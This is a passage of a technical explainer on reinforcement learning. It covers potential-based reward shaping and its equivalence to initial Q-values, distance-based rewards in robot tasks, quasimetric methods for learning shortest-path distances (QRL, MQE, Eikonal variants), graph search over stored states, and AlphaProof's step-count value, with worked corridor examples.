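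Potential-based shaping also cannot fix a bad task reward. If the step penalty makes falling through a hatch the best policy, as in the earlier example, it remains the best policy under any potential-based shaping.

### The corridor with exact distances

Which potential helps most? Since V′ = V* − Φ under the best policy, choosing Φ = V* makes every best value zero. In the corridor without discounting, that means Φ(s) = −d(s), and the shaped reward for a step from s to s′ is

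−1 + d(s) − d(s′)

For a goal at cell 9, this gives:

| Move | Distance before and after | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, in any cell | d to d − 1 | 0 |
| Left in cell 0 | 9 to 9 | −1 |
| Left in any other cell | d to d + 1 | −2 |
| Drop from cell 6 | 3 to 7 | −5 |

Each of these rewards is the negative of the number of wasted steps given in the section on shortest paths. In the 14-step trip that includes the drop, the agent now receives 0 thirteen times and −5 once, at the step where it made the mistake. Credit assignment is trivial because the reward at each step reflects the full consequence of the action just taken.

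If all estimates start at 0 and the learning rate is 1, the agent now learns each Q-value by trying the action once. The best action in every cell keeps an estimate of 0, so the target for any action is its shaped reward, which is already the correct value. Values no longer have to spread back from the goal one cell at a time.

The first trip to the goal is hardly any faster, though. With ties broken in favour of left, then the drop, then right, the greedy agent takes 31 steps with shaping and 32 without. An untried action has an estimate of 0, the same as the best action's, so the agent still tries every wrong action once. On the second trip, the shaped agent walks straight to cell 9 in nine steps. The unshaped agent turns around in cell 2, where left and right both have an estimate of −2, and goes back to cell 0.

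With discounting, the rewards come out at zero only if the potential is the discounted value. At γ = 0.9, the drop then earns −2.99 instead of −5. Shaping doesn't change the differences between actions, because it subtracts the same Φ(s) from every Q-value in a state. At γ = 0.99 and a distance of 500 steps, the gap is still only 0.013, but the network now has to output 0 and −0.013 instead of two values near −99.

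Researchers have also used potential differences to assign credit to the actions of language-model agents. *PGPO* (2026) estimates a potential for each situation that recurs across attempts at the same task, based on the outcomes of those attempts. It then credits each action with the resulting change in potential, so an action can score poorly even in a successful attempt.

### What an estimated distance leaves to learn

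Anyone who knew the exact distances could skip the learning, so in practice the potential is an estimate, Φ(s) = −d̂(s). The remaining value is then

V′(s) = −d(s) + d̂(s)

which is the error of the estimate. In the U-shaped corridor, with straight-line distance as the estimate and no discounting, the values are:

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
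| True distance | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Straight-line distance | 1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value left to learn | −8 | −6.6 | −4.8 | −2.8 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is exact beyond the bend, so the agent has nothing left to learn there, but before the bend it has to learn that the wall exists. Walking right from cell 0 earns −1.4 and pressing left earns −1, so the immediate rewards favor the wrong action, as they did with the crude distance reward. This time the error is temporary, because the complete walk has a shaped return of −8, while pressing left forever has a return of minus infinity.

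An error in the distance estimate delays reward only where the error changes from one cell to the next. In the straight corridor with the goal at cell 2, an estimate that ignores the drop is three steps too long for each of cells 6 to 9, so walking left from cell 9 to cell 6 earns 0 per step, as it would with perfect distances. In cell 5 the estimate is only one step too long, so stepping right to cell 6 earns −2, and the drop then earns +3. The agent has to propagate that +3 back one step to learn that going right from cell 5 is worth 1 and going left is worth 0.

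*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews work by Laud and DeJong, who describe this benefit as a shorter reward horizon, meaning fewer decisions between an action and an informative reward. They show that when the horizon is short, learning time is polynomial in the size of a critical region of the task instead of the whole task. The invariance proof does not guarantee faster learning, since it also holds for a potential that steers the agent away from the goal.

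### The gridworld experiments of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell tested shaping on square grids with the start and the goal in opposite corners, a step penalty and no discounting. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. As Klassen explains, an agent heading for the goal then makes about 0.8 cells of progress per step from most places, which suggests the potential

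Φ₀(s) = −(number of rows and columns to the goal)/0.8

The experiments compared learning without shaping, with the potential Φ₀, and with half of Φ₀. Shaping sped up learning, and even the halved potential helped, although it leaves roughly half of each value to learn.

In a second task, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Distance to the goal is a poor measure of progress here, because the agent may have to move away from the goal to fetch the next flag. The potential was instead based on an estimate of the time left, which treated the five stages as equally long. With n stages complete and the agent on average halfway through the next one, the estimated time left is (5 − n − 0.5)/5 of t, where t is a rough estimate for the whole task. This potential also sped up learning, and a more finely tuned estimate worked even better. A potential can therefore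 be rough and still useful, provided that it tracks the steps left in the task and not just the agent's position.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a table-based learner can get the same effect without extra rewards by adding Φ(s) to its initial estimates. If one learner starts with Q₀(s, a) and receives shaping rewards, while another starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the ordinary reward, every update changes their estimates by the same amount as long as both see the same steps.

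The proof is by induction. Suppose the second learner's estimates have so far stayed exactly Φ above the first's. On the next step, the first learner's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second learner's higher estimate for the next state adds γΦ(s′) to its error, and its higher estimate for the current state subtracts Φ(s), so its error equals the first learner's. Both learners therefore change their estimates equally, and the gap between them stays at Φ. Within a state, the gap is the same for all actions, so any rule that depends only on the differences between Q-values picks actions with the same probabilities for both learners. These rules include greedy choice and the usual ways of adding random exploration to it.

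In the corridor, shaping with −d is therefore the same as starting every estimate in cell 0 at −9, every estimate in cell 1 at −8, and so on. When the estimates are stored in a table, Wiewiora advises setting their starting values and leaving the reward unchanged. This is harder with a neural network because nobody can set its outputs state by state, so a shaping reward is more practical there.

Because of this equivalence, the warning about starting values that are too low also applies to potentials. At γ = 0.99, suppose every state outside the goal has a potential of −100. Each ordinary step then earns a shaping reward of −99 + 100 = 1, which cancels the step penalty. The step into the goal earns −1 + 100 = 99, so a goal reward of 99 replaces the step penalty. The best policy is unchanged, but an agent whose estimates start at zero loses the systematic exploration that the step penalty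 gave it. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a similar later result that learning speed depends on how optimistic the starting values are compared with the potential.

### Scaling and offsetting the potential

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that if all estimates start at Q₀, the first update raises the estimate for an action only if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. Ideally, the potential gives steps that increase it a shaped reward above this threshold and all other steps a shaped reward below it.

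Even the ideal potential, V*, can miss the threshold. Using it on a 25-by-25 grid with a goal reward, Müller and Kudenko found that agents whose values started at −1 or 1 had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. Agents that started at 0 did well quickly but remained unstable for a long time, because untried actions looked as good as the best ones, like the ties in the corridor. Setting the starting values very slightly below those of the best actions solved the problem.

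An undiscounted distance can mislead the agent in a discounted task. With Φ = −d and γ = 0.99, an agent 500 steps from the goal gets a total reward of 4.99 for a step forward and 3.01 for a step back. Both are positive, so an agent whose estimates start at 0 tends to repeat whichever it tries first. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential gives some small changes the wrong sign, and they reduce the problem with potentials that grow exponentially.

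Their main remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except terminal states. Adding b/(γ − 1) raises the reward for every nonterminal step by b, which should be set to (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where Q₀ is the initial value estimate and r is the usual reward per step. If r is −1 and Q₀ is 0, then b is 1, which cancels the step penalty so that only the original potential guides the agent. On the grid, with γ = 0.95 and a potential based on the number of rows and columns to the goal, only the offset given by this formula led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

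With the step penalty, some runs succeeded quickly and others not at all. At γ = 0.95, an offset of b = 1 lowers the potentials by 20, which adds 20 to the reward for any ending. The experiment counted reaching the 250-step limit as an ending, so some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had run out of time. Scaling the potential cannot replace the offset, because a scale large enough to have an effect also makes the wrong endings attractive or the goal unattractive.

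The method also helped a DQN in MountainCar, where the reward is −1 per step and the potential was the car's speed. The agent solved the task reliably only with an offset of 0 or 1, and 1 gave the best policies, as the formula predicts. Speed is an imperfect guide because the car has to slow down to change direction, but the agent learned to do so anyway.

### Distance instead of success

The best-known negative result about distance rewards is from the 2017 robot experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues. They replaced the success test in all three tasks with rewards of the form

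r = λ |g − x|^p − |g − x′|^p

where x and x′ are the positions of the object before and after the action. With λ = 0 this penalizes distance, and with λ = 1 it pays for progress. DDPG did not solve any of the tasks with any of these rewards, whether or not it used relabelling. Rescaling the distances, clipping large ones and rewarding the gripper for approaching the object did not help either.

Andrychowicz and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the reward measures something other than success. The reward that did best was minus the squared distance in metres, so a box 8 centimetres from the target gets -0.0064 per step and a box 6 centimetres away gets -0.0036. The difference is tiny, although only the closer box counts as a success. The second explanation is that the reward penalizes clumsy attempts. An agent that cannot yet control the box mostly pushes it the wrong way,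 and in some runs it learned not to touch the box at all.

These rewards are not potential-based shaping, because the success reward is missing. Had they been exactly potential-based, every policy would have had the same return from a given start, leaving nothing to learn. The version that pays for progress lacks the factor γ, and that omission is its only source of preferences. If the run continues indefinitely, its return is

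|g − x₀|^p + (1 − γ) × (return of the version with λ = 0)

so the two versions rank all policies identically. The experiment shows that distance was a poor substitute for success on these tasks. It did not test distance as an addition.

Plappert and colleagues reported milder results in a benchmark published a year later. They trained DDPG on four arm tasks and several tasks with a robot hand, with and without relabelling, and with either a success reward or a dense reward based on distance. They ran each combination five times. All four combinations learned the easiest task, moving the gripper to a point. On the other arm tasks, DDPG did best with relabelling and the success reward. It also learned with relabelling and the dense reward, but less well. Without relabelling, the dense reward was usually easier to learn from. On the hand tasks, relabelling again worked much better with the success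 reward, while DDPG without relabelling often learned nothing.

This fits the view that distance rewards and relabelling are partly substitutes, since both make up for the same lack of information. An agent rarely sees a success without relabelling, so even a flawed distance reward is useful. Once relabelling supplies frequent successes, the flaws matter more.

Plappert and colleagues suggest two such flaws. The dense reward makes the value function harder to represent, because the function has to include distances between positions and, for the hand, differences between rotations. With the success reward, the network mainly has to separate success from failure. The dense reward also favours one way of doing the task. For example, it may be best to grip an object firmly before turning it, but a reward based on the current angle encourages the agent to start turning at once.

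Adding distance as a potential would remove the second problem for the best policy, though not for early exploration. Whether it would remove the first depends on the distance estimate. With exact distances, the remaining value function is simply zero everywhere. With straight-line distances, the network has to learn where they are wrong, which may be nearly everywhere for a hand turning a block in its fingers. A better potential would be based on the number of steps the agent needs, but nobody can write that down for such a task, so the agent has to learn it from experience.

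## Learning shortest-path distances from experience

A recording of an agent's behaviour shows how many steps the agent took to get from one state to another, which may be many more than necessary. In the walk 0-1-2-1-2-3, the agent took five steps to get from cell 0 to cell 3, when three would have been enough. The behaviour distance is the average number of steps between two states in the recordings, and the optimal distance is the shortest-path distance d(s, g). A learner can calculate behaviour distances directly from the recordings, but it has to infer optimal distances.

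### Why counting steps is not enough

Suppose the recordings come from an agent that moves at random through the corridor until it reaches its goal. It takes 55 steps on average to get from cell 8 to cell 9, and 201 from cell 0. A network trained to predict step counts would learn these averages instead of the shortest distances, 1 and 9. The averages are far too large but still in the right order, so an agent that always moved to the neighbour with the smallest number would walk straight to cell 9.

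For a goal at cell 2, the behaviour distances also put cells 4 and 6 in the wrong order. The distance is 8.8 from cell 4 and 9.6 from cell 6, because the random agent takes the drop only one time in three when in cell 6. An agent in cell 5 that followed these distances would walk left and reach the goal in three steps, instead of going right and taking the drop to reach it in two.

Using the fastest recorded trip instead of the average does not solve the problem. In the walk above, that trip still takes five steps, and when moves are random, the fastest trip may have been a lucky one.

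Contrastive learning has the same limitation. It trains a network to distinguish states that came later in the same run from states picked at random. The network gives a pair of states a high score if the recorded behaviour often led from one to the other, so a pair can score low even if the agent could have got from one to the other in a few steps.

To find optimal distances, a learner has to join moves from different parts of the data into routes and prefer the shorter ones. Q-learning does this by bootstrapping from the best next action; other methods use the triangle inequality.

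### A cap on every step and a push apart

Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning (QRL), the method that Wang and colleagues designed for quasimetric networks, starts with a network that obeys the triangle inequality whatever its parameters are. An encoder turns each state into a vector, and a fixed formula computes a distance from two vectors. A simple formula of this kind is

d(x, y) = max(0, x₁ − y₁, x₂ − y₂, …)

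which is the largest amount by which any coordinate of x exceeds the same coordinate of y. The excess of x over z in a coordinate is the excess of x over y plus the excess of y over z, so a detour through y can never make the total smaller. The distance can also depend on direction. For example, let the vector for each cell list its optimal distances to cells 0 to 9:

- cell 6: 3, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3
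- cell 2: 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7

The largest excess of cell 6 over cell 2 is 1, and the largest excess of cell 2 over cell 6 is 4. These are the correct distances in the two directions. Wang and colleagues use a more complex formula that can approximate any quasimetric, so a network that uses it can represent optimal distances, which always form a quasimetric.

Training then solves this problem:

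maximise the average of d(s, g) over random pairs of states

subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′

Suppose the recordings from the corridor contain every possible move. The caps and the triangle inequality then limit every distance. For example, d(0, 9) is at most d(0, 1) + d(1, 2) + … + d(8, 9), which is at most 9, and d(5, 2) is at most d(5, 6) + d(6, 2), which is at most 2 because of the drop. In general, no allowed distance between two states can exceed the length of the shortest recorded route between them.

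The true shortest-path distances are allowed because they obey the triangle inequality and no single move covers a distance of more than 1. They reach the upper limit for all 90 pairs of different cells, with a total of 287. Any other allowed distances are below the limit for at least one pair, so their total is smaller. The solution is therefore d(s, g).

Each part is necessary. Without the push, setting every distance to zero would satisfy all the caps. The caps stop the distances from growing forever, and the triangle inequality extends that limit to pairs of cells that no single move connects. Wang and colleagues compare the method to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain determines how far apart they can get.

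The learned distance is the length of the shortest path over recorded moves. If the recordings never included the drop, the learned distance from cell 6 to cell 2 would be 4. If they contained no route between two states, nothing would limit how far the push could raise the distance between them. In practice, the network generalises from similar states, and the training objective gives less weight to distances that are already large. Training raises a multiplier on the penalty for breaking the caps while the average violation is too large, and lowers it otherwise.

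Wang and colleagues also prove an approximate version of the result. If the network exceeds each cap by less than a small ε, its distances are, with high probability, within √ε of 1 + ε times the true distances. The factor of 1 + ε does not affect which state looks closest to the goal, because it scales all distances equally.

To choose an action, the agent needs to know where each action leads as well as the distances between states. QRL therefore trains a second network to predict the encoding of the next state. The triangle inequality limits the effect of errors in this prediction. If the predicted and actual next states are within δ of each other in both directions, the estimated distance to any goal, however distant, changes by at most δ.

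### MountainCar, mazes and robot arms

Wang and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on MountainCar, dividing position and speed into 160 intervals each. With only 25,600 states, they could calculate the true distances. A random policy generated the data. The table shows average scores for reaching the top of the hill and for reaching nine different states, where 100 corresponds to full knowledge of the dynamics:

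| Method | Top of the hill | Nine goals |
|---|---|---|
| QRL | 95.89 | 85.55 |
| QRL with a symmetric distance | 96.13 | 73.27 |
| Q-learning with relabelling | 89.27 | 22.06 |
| The same with a quasimetric network | 96.33 | 85.53 |
| Contrastive learning | 83.91 | 53.75 |
| Contrastive learning with a quasimetric network | 83.90 | 72.28 |
| Exact planning with recorded moves only | 69.22 | 75.89 |

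The contrastive values mostly resembled those of the random policy that produced the data. They missed the sharp boundaries between states where a good policy can reach the goal quickly and states where it first has to build up speed. With nine goals, QRL beat exact planning with the recorded moves, so its network must have generalised to moves not in the data.

The quasimetric network alone raised Q-learning's score from 22 to 86, as high as QRL's. QRL's training objective therefore did not improve control on this task, although QRL learned faster and its values were closer to the true ones.

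The objective mattered more on simulated robot arms. Only QRL and contrastive learning learned to push and slide objects when the agent received exact positions, and QRL needed about a fifth as much data for pushing. DDPG with relabelling and a quasimetric network was among the worst methods. Wang and colleagues think this is because the method relies on the values of intermediate policies, which may violate the triangle inequality. In a set of simple mazes, where a score of 100 matches a hand-written controller, QRL averaged 142 for a fixed goal and 163 for random goals. The strongest alternatives scored 123 and 151.

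### When moves have random results

QRL assumes that every action has one fixed result. It caps the distance across every recorded step at 1, even if that step succeeded by luck. On the slippery floor, where a move to the right fails one time in five, it would learn a distance of 9 from cell 0 to cell 9 instead of the true average of 11.25. The error is much worse with the catapult, because a single successful throw from cell 0 to cell 9 caps that distance at 1, and no number of failed throws can raise it.

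Myers and colleagues proposed a distance that takes failures into account. Let V_g(s) be the expected number of visits to g after starting in s, with each visit discounted by γ for every step of delay. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, write the distance in the form

V_g(s) = V_g(g) e^(−d(s, g))

The factor V_g(g) corrects for how long the agent stays at the goal or how often it returns. Without it, a goal that the agent can hold would seem closer than one that it has to leave again. Dividing V_g(s) by V_g(g) leaves the average of γ^T, where T is the time of the first arrival, so

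d(s, g) = −log(average of γ^T)

If T is always the same, this equals T log(1/γ), which is proportional to the number of steps. At γ = 0.9, using the catapult gives an average of 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, equivalent to a trip of 14.2 steps. Walking takes nine steps, so the agent correctly prefers to walk.

Minimizing this distance favors gambles in the same way as maximizing the discounted rewards it is based on. Unlike the average arrival time, the distance stays finite when the agent might never arrive.

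The formula works for any policy, so it can give either a behaviour distance or an optimal one. Myers and colleagues first learned the distance by contrastive learning, which recovers the behaviour distance. TMD, a 2025 follow-up, starts from that distance and tightens it towards the optimal one.

### Jumping to a later state

The method of Zheng and colleagues, Multistep Quasimetric Estimation (MQE), combines this distance with longer updates. For each recorded action a in state s, it picks a waypoint w that the agent reached k steps later. If moves have fixed results, the target for the distance after that action is

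d((s, a), g) ← k log(1/γ) + d(w, g)

When actions have random results, MQE averages γ^k e^(−d(w, g)) over the recorded outcomes, including failures. Here g is the goal and w is a waypoint k steps ahead. The waypoint is the next state one time in five. Otherwise k is random and averages about 20 steps, unless the goal comes sooner.

A second training term pushes d(s, (s, a)), the distance from a state s to taking action a in it, towards zero. If this distance is zero for every action, the triangle inequality ensures that the distance from s to the goal g is no greater than the distance from any (s, a) to g. The value of a state therefore reflects its best action, as in Q-learning.

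Like other multi-step targets, long jumps include any detours in the recordings. The triangle inequality can correct for some of these detours by joining shorter stretches, but Zheng and colleagues prove only that the resulting policy is at least as good as the one that produced the data, not that the learned distances are optimal.

MQE achieved an average success rate of 36.3 per cent on 95 tasks, compared with 18.7 per cent for HIQL and 9.8 per cent for QRL. Most of the tasks came from OGBench, a benchmark for learning to reach goals from fixed datasets. It includes mazes for a moving point, a four-legged ant and a humanoid, as well as puzzles and object-moving tasks for a robot arm. In the "stitch" datasets, every run is short, so the agent has to join pieces of several runs to reach a distant goal.

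The difference was largest over long distances. Zheng and colleagues built a maze 50 per cent larger than any in OGBench, which can take an ant up to 4,000 steps to cross. With training runs only four metres long, MQE succeeded 27.6 per cent of the time, and no other method exceeded 0.5 per cent. HIQL handled objects better than MQE when working from camera images, succeeding 59.4 per cent of the time on one cube task, compared with 25.9 per cent for MQE.

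The choice of waypoints strongly affected the success rate. When the humanoid learned the giant maze from short runs, the usual mixture of waypoints gave a success rate of 26.5 per cent, compared with zero for always using the next state and 1.7 per cent for always jumping 50 steps. Updates therefore have to cover enough distance to spread value quickly, but some also have to keep neighbouring states consistent.

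Zheng and colleagues also trained a physical robot arm on recordings of single tasks, such as putting one object on a plate. They then tested whether it could move several objects in a row, given only an image of the final result. MQE succeeded in 12 of 15 trials with one object, 10 with two, 4 with three and 2 with four. None of the other methods tested succeeded with four objects.

### Limiting the slope

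QRL's caps apply only along recorded moves, which in a continuous space may cover only a few of the possible directions from each state. *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) replaces these caps with a condition on the slope of the distance function.

Suppose the agent moves from s to s′ in a short time Δt, and distance now means travel time. The triangle inequality gives d(s, g) ≤ Δt + d(s′, g), so the distance to the goal cannot fall by more than 1 per unit of time. On the best route, it falls at exactly that rate. If the agent can move in every direction at speed 1, the best direction is the one in which the distance falls most steeply, so the steepest slope must be 1:

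‖∇_s d(s, g)‖ = 1

Giammarino and Qureshi keep the quasimetric network and the objective that pushes states and goals apart, but penalise the learned distance where its slope differs from 1, the value the Eikonal equation requires. Their method, Eik-QRL, needs only a collection of states and goals, with no recorded moves between them, and each sample constrains the distance in all directions at once.

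The equation describes a moving point fairly well, but an ant has to coordinate eight joints before it can go anywhere. Quasimetric networks also become much harder to fit as the number of dimensions grows. A second version, Eik-HiQRL, therefore applies the equation only to the robot's position in the maze. A high-level policy uses the resulting distances to choose subgoals, and a low-level policy with its own value function controls the joints. These are the success rates in per cent:

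| Task | QRL | Eik-QRL | Eik-HiQRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze, long runs | 69 | 82 | 73 |
| Point, giant maze, short runs | 51 | 73 | 62 |
| Ant, large maze, long runs | 54 | 74 | 86 |
| Ant, large maze, short runs | 15 | 23 | 81 |
| Ant, giant maze, long runs | 0 | 8 | 59 |
| Ant, giant maze, short runs | 0 | 0 | 47 |

The new constraint also reduced collisions for the point agent. In the giant maze with long runs, the QRL agent touched a wall 60 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for Eik-QRL. The results for the ant are harder to interpret because Eik-QRL used a two-level policy and QRL did not. When Giammarino and Qureshi gave QRL a two-level policy, the two methods performed about equally on the ant mazes. Most of the improvement on those mazes came from measuring distance between positions instead of between complete body states.

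Like QRL, both versions assume that taking the same action in the same state always has the same result. In mazes with random teleporters, which break this assumption, Eik-HiQRL still reached the goal 46 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 33 per cent for QRL.

The approach works less well when a robot has to handle objects. On a task with a single cube, Eik-HiQRL succeeded 12 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for contrastive learning and 31 per cent for HIQL. The distance to the goal can jump when a gripper touches or loses an object, and a function with a slope of 1 everywhere cannot represent such jumps.

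Walls also cause jumps in distance. In the U-shaped corridor, cells 0 and 9 are on opposite sides of a wall, but cell 0 is 9 steps from the goal at cell 9. The Eikonal equation gives the slope of the distance on either side but has no term for the wall.

### What the controls can do in a finite time

Yamada and colleagues argue that the slope condition should reflect how the agent can move. A car cannot slide sideways, but its driver can shift it sideways by turning, driving forward, turning back and reversing. The Eikonal equation sets the slope as if the car could move sideways as fast as it drives forward. But a condition based only on what the car can do at a single instant leaves the sideways slope unlimited, because the car has no sideways speed at any instant.

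Yamada and colleagues work this out for a simplified car that turns and drives at speed 1. If each of the four moves takes time Δt, the car returns to its original heading and forward position but shifts sideways by (Δt)². The whole manoeuvre takes τ = 4Δt, so the shift is τ²/16. With τ = 0.4, the car shifts by 0.01, and repeating the manoeuvre 100 times shifts it by 1 in a time of 40. The sideways slope of the distance therefore cannot exceed 40, or 16/τ in general. As τ shrinks to zero, this bound grows to infinity and no longer limits the slope.

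Their method, ReQRL, uses a fixed, finite τ. Let R be the set of all displacements δ that the agent can achieve in that time. ReQRL requires that

max over δ in R of (−∇_s d(s, g) · δ) = τ

In words, the largest drop in distance, estimated from the slope, that any achievable movement can produce must equal the time the movement takes. If the agent can move equally fast in every direction, R is a ball and the condition reduces to the Eikonal equation.

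To estimate R, ReQRL fits a linear model with a constant term to the recorded steps and applies it k times in a row. The resulting set has a simple shape, so a formula gives the maximum directly and training does not have to try out sequences of actions. Yamada and colleagues used 1 step for the point, 12 for the ant and 48 for the humanoid.

ReQRL handles walls with a separate condition. It estimates where the walls are from the regions that the recorded states occupy, and requires that the distance to the goal not decrease in the direction that leads through a wall. In the U-shaped corridor, this rules out a distance function that decreases when moving from cell 0 through the wall.

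The table gives success rates in per cent for Ahn and colleagues' method (the n-step jumps column), three earlier quasimetric and subgoal methods, and GAS, a 2025 method that searches a graph of key states.

| Task | QRL | Eik-HiQRL | ReQRL | n-step jumps | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze, short runs | 59 | 60 | 81 | 9 | 71 |
| Ant, giant maze, long runs | 0 | 56 | 77 | 35 | 47 |
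| Ant, giant maze, short runs | 0 | 41 | 67 | 3 | 72 |
| Ant, large maze, noisy exploration | 0 | 9 | 83 | 79 | 92 |
| Humanoid, large maze, short runs | 3 | 63 | 89 | 56 | 82 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, long runs | 1 | 80 | 86 | 95 | 86 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, short runs | 0 | 66 | 79 | 79 | 83 |

The comparison with Eik-HiQRL is the most informative, because it and ReQRL use the same kind of quasimetric network and two-level policy. QRL has only one policy, so its low scores are not due only to its constraints. GAS performs about as well as ReQRL overall, and Yamada and colleagues did not compare against MQE.

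The best evidence for their argument comes from a simulated car in the same mazes. In the giant maze, ReQRL succeeded 60 per cent of the time with long runs and 45 per cent with short ones, compared with 13 and 5 per cent for Eik-HiQRL and 40 and 31 per cent for GAS. ReQRL's advantage over Eik-HiQRL was larger than it was for the ant, as expected if the difference comes from accounting for how the car can move. However, the experiment did not separate this effect from that of the wall condition.

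ReQRL needs more prior knowledge than QRL because the designer has to choose the coordinates that matter for the goal, such as the robot's position, and the variables for the linear model. The method also assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same result, and Yamada and colleagues tested it only on existing datasets.

### Searching over stored states

A network's distance estimates can be accurate for nearby states and unreliable for distant ones. Search on the Replay Buffer (Eysenbach et al., 2019) uses only the short estimates and adds them up to cover longer distances. It first learns a Q-function and a policy with the step penalty and hindsight relabelling. It then builds a graph whose nodes are states the agent has visited. It draws an arrow from one state to another if the estimated distance is below a threshold, and uses that estimate as the arrow's length. A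 standard algorithm finds the shortest route through the graph, and the agent uses the policy to reach the first waypoint on it.

Suppose the corridor agent's estimates are correct up to 3 steps, but it wrongly estimates that cell 9 is 5 steps from cell 0. If the graph excludes estimates above 3, the shortest route goes through cells 3 and 6, with a correct length of 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. The agent can follow this route without relying on its estimate from cell 0 to cell 9.

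Underestimating a distance does more harm than overestimating it. If the network estimates that getting from cell 0 to cell 8 takes 2 steps, the graph contains a route to cell 9 of length 3, and the search will choose it. Eysenbach and colleagues call such underestimates "wormholes". To make them less likely, they trained several networks on the same data and used the average or the largest of their estimates. This raised success by 10 to 20 per cent for goals at least 10 steps away.

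Instead of a single number, each network outputs a probability for every distance up to a limit, with a last category for everything beyond it. An unreachable goal belongs in that last category, so the network never has to output minus infinity. The Bellman update simply shifts all the probabilities along by one step. With single-number outputs, the agent did worse than one that moved at random.

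In simulated houses, where the agent saw only images, the method reached goals up to 20 steps away about 90 per cent of the time, while the success of other methods fell quickly with distance. In 22 houses not used in training, after collecting 1,000 images in each, it reached almost 80 per cent of goals 10 steps away and 40 per cent of those 20 steps away. The same policy without search reached less than 20 per cent of the nearer goals and almost none of the farther ones.

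A comparison with an earlier graph method, semi-parametric topological memory, shows that the kind of distance matters. The earlier method learned distances for a random policy. Its policy for reaching waypoints was at least as good as that of Eysenbach and colleagues, and swapping the two policies did not change the results. But their distances were 22 per cent better, on a standard measure, at predicting which states the policy could reach, and this accounts for their method's greater success.

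Building the graph can take a lot of computation. With 1,000 stored states, the network has to estimate a million distances, although it can do so once and reuse the results.

### The distance to a proof

Learned distances can also guide a search through states the agent has never visited. Wang and colleagues point out that a distance obeying QRL's caps never overestimates the length of a route. A*, a search algorithm that explores states in order of steps taken plus estimated steps remaining, always finds a shortest path when it uses such a distance as its estimate.

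AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, uses an estimate of the remaining steps to guide its search for mathematical proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an agent that works in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A state consists of the known facts and the statements still to prove, and an action is a command, called a tactic, that changes them. Each tactic earns a reward of −1 until the proof is complete, like each step in the corridor.

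However, a tactic can split a problem into several parts, all of which need a proof. The value is then the lowest value among the parts, not their sum. If one part needs three more tactics and another needs eight, the value is −8. A state's value thus corresponds to minus the number of tactics in the longest remaining branch of the proof. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages the agent to split problems into parts of similar difficulty. A split into parts that need five and six tactics has a value of −6, which is better than −8 even though both splits need 11 tactics in total.

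A network with three billion parameters estimates this value and generates tactics to try, and the search uses both to decide which partial proofs to extend. The estimate reflects proofs the agent has found, so it may exceed the length of the shortest possible proof. The goal is always to complete the proof, so the system has no distances between different goals to check against one another.

AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after two to three days of additional training on variants of each problem. Its search also became more efficient during its main training. The final version solved about 30 per cent of past Olympiad problems with 300 search steps, a rate earlier versions could not reach even with far more steps. Better tactic suggestions and better estimates of the remaining steps both contributed, but the experiment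 does not show how much each did.

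## Using learned distances as a training signal

A learned distance can do more than point to the next state. It can also score actions the agent has already taken, and a policy can learn from those scores. Suppose a network predicts that the goal is d̂(s) steps from state s, and N steps later the agent is in s′. The score is

A = d̂(s) − d̂(s′) − N

Researchers call this the advantage. It is positive if the predicted distance fell by more than the number of steps the agent took. With exact distances, the advantage of a single step is minus the number of steps it wastes, so the advantage is never positive.

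The scores remain useful when the estimate describes past behaviour. An agent that moves at random needs 159 steps on average to get from cell 6 to cell 9. It needs 171 from cell 5, 108 from cell 7 and 195 from cell 2. In cell 6, going right therefore scores 159 − 108 − 1 = 50, going left scores −13 and the drop scores −37. These scores average zero because 159 is the average result of choosing among the three actions at random. A positive score means an action is better than what this agent usually does in that cell. Going right has a positive score in every cell, so an agent that copies only actions with positive scores walks straight to the goal.

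Over a run of T steps that ends at the goal, the one-step scores add up to d̂(s₀) − T, because the intermediate predictions cancel. If moves have fixed results and no action in the run scores below zero, the run takes at most d̂(s₀) steps, so the new behaviour is at least as fast as the old average.

One round may not find the shortest route, though. For a goal at cell 2, the random agent's distances put cells 4 and 6 in the wrong order, so going right in cell 5 scores −0.4 and the agent avoids the shortcut. But in cell 6 the drop scores 8.6, so the improved agent always takes it. If the network then learns from this agent's runs, the distance becomes 1 from cell 6 and 3 from cell 5. Going right in cell 5 now scores 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the agent finds the shortcut.

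In *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019) alternate between learning the distances for the current policy and improving that policy, using the negative distance as the reward at every step. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the policy converges to one that minimises the distance from any state to any goal.

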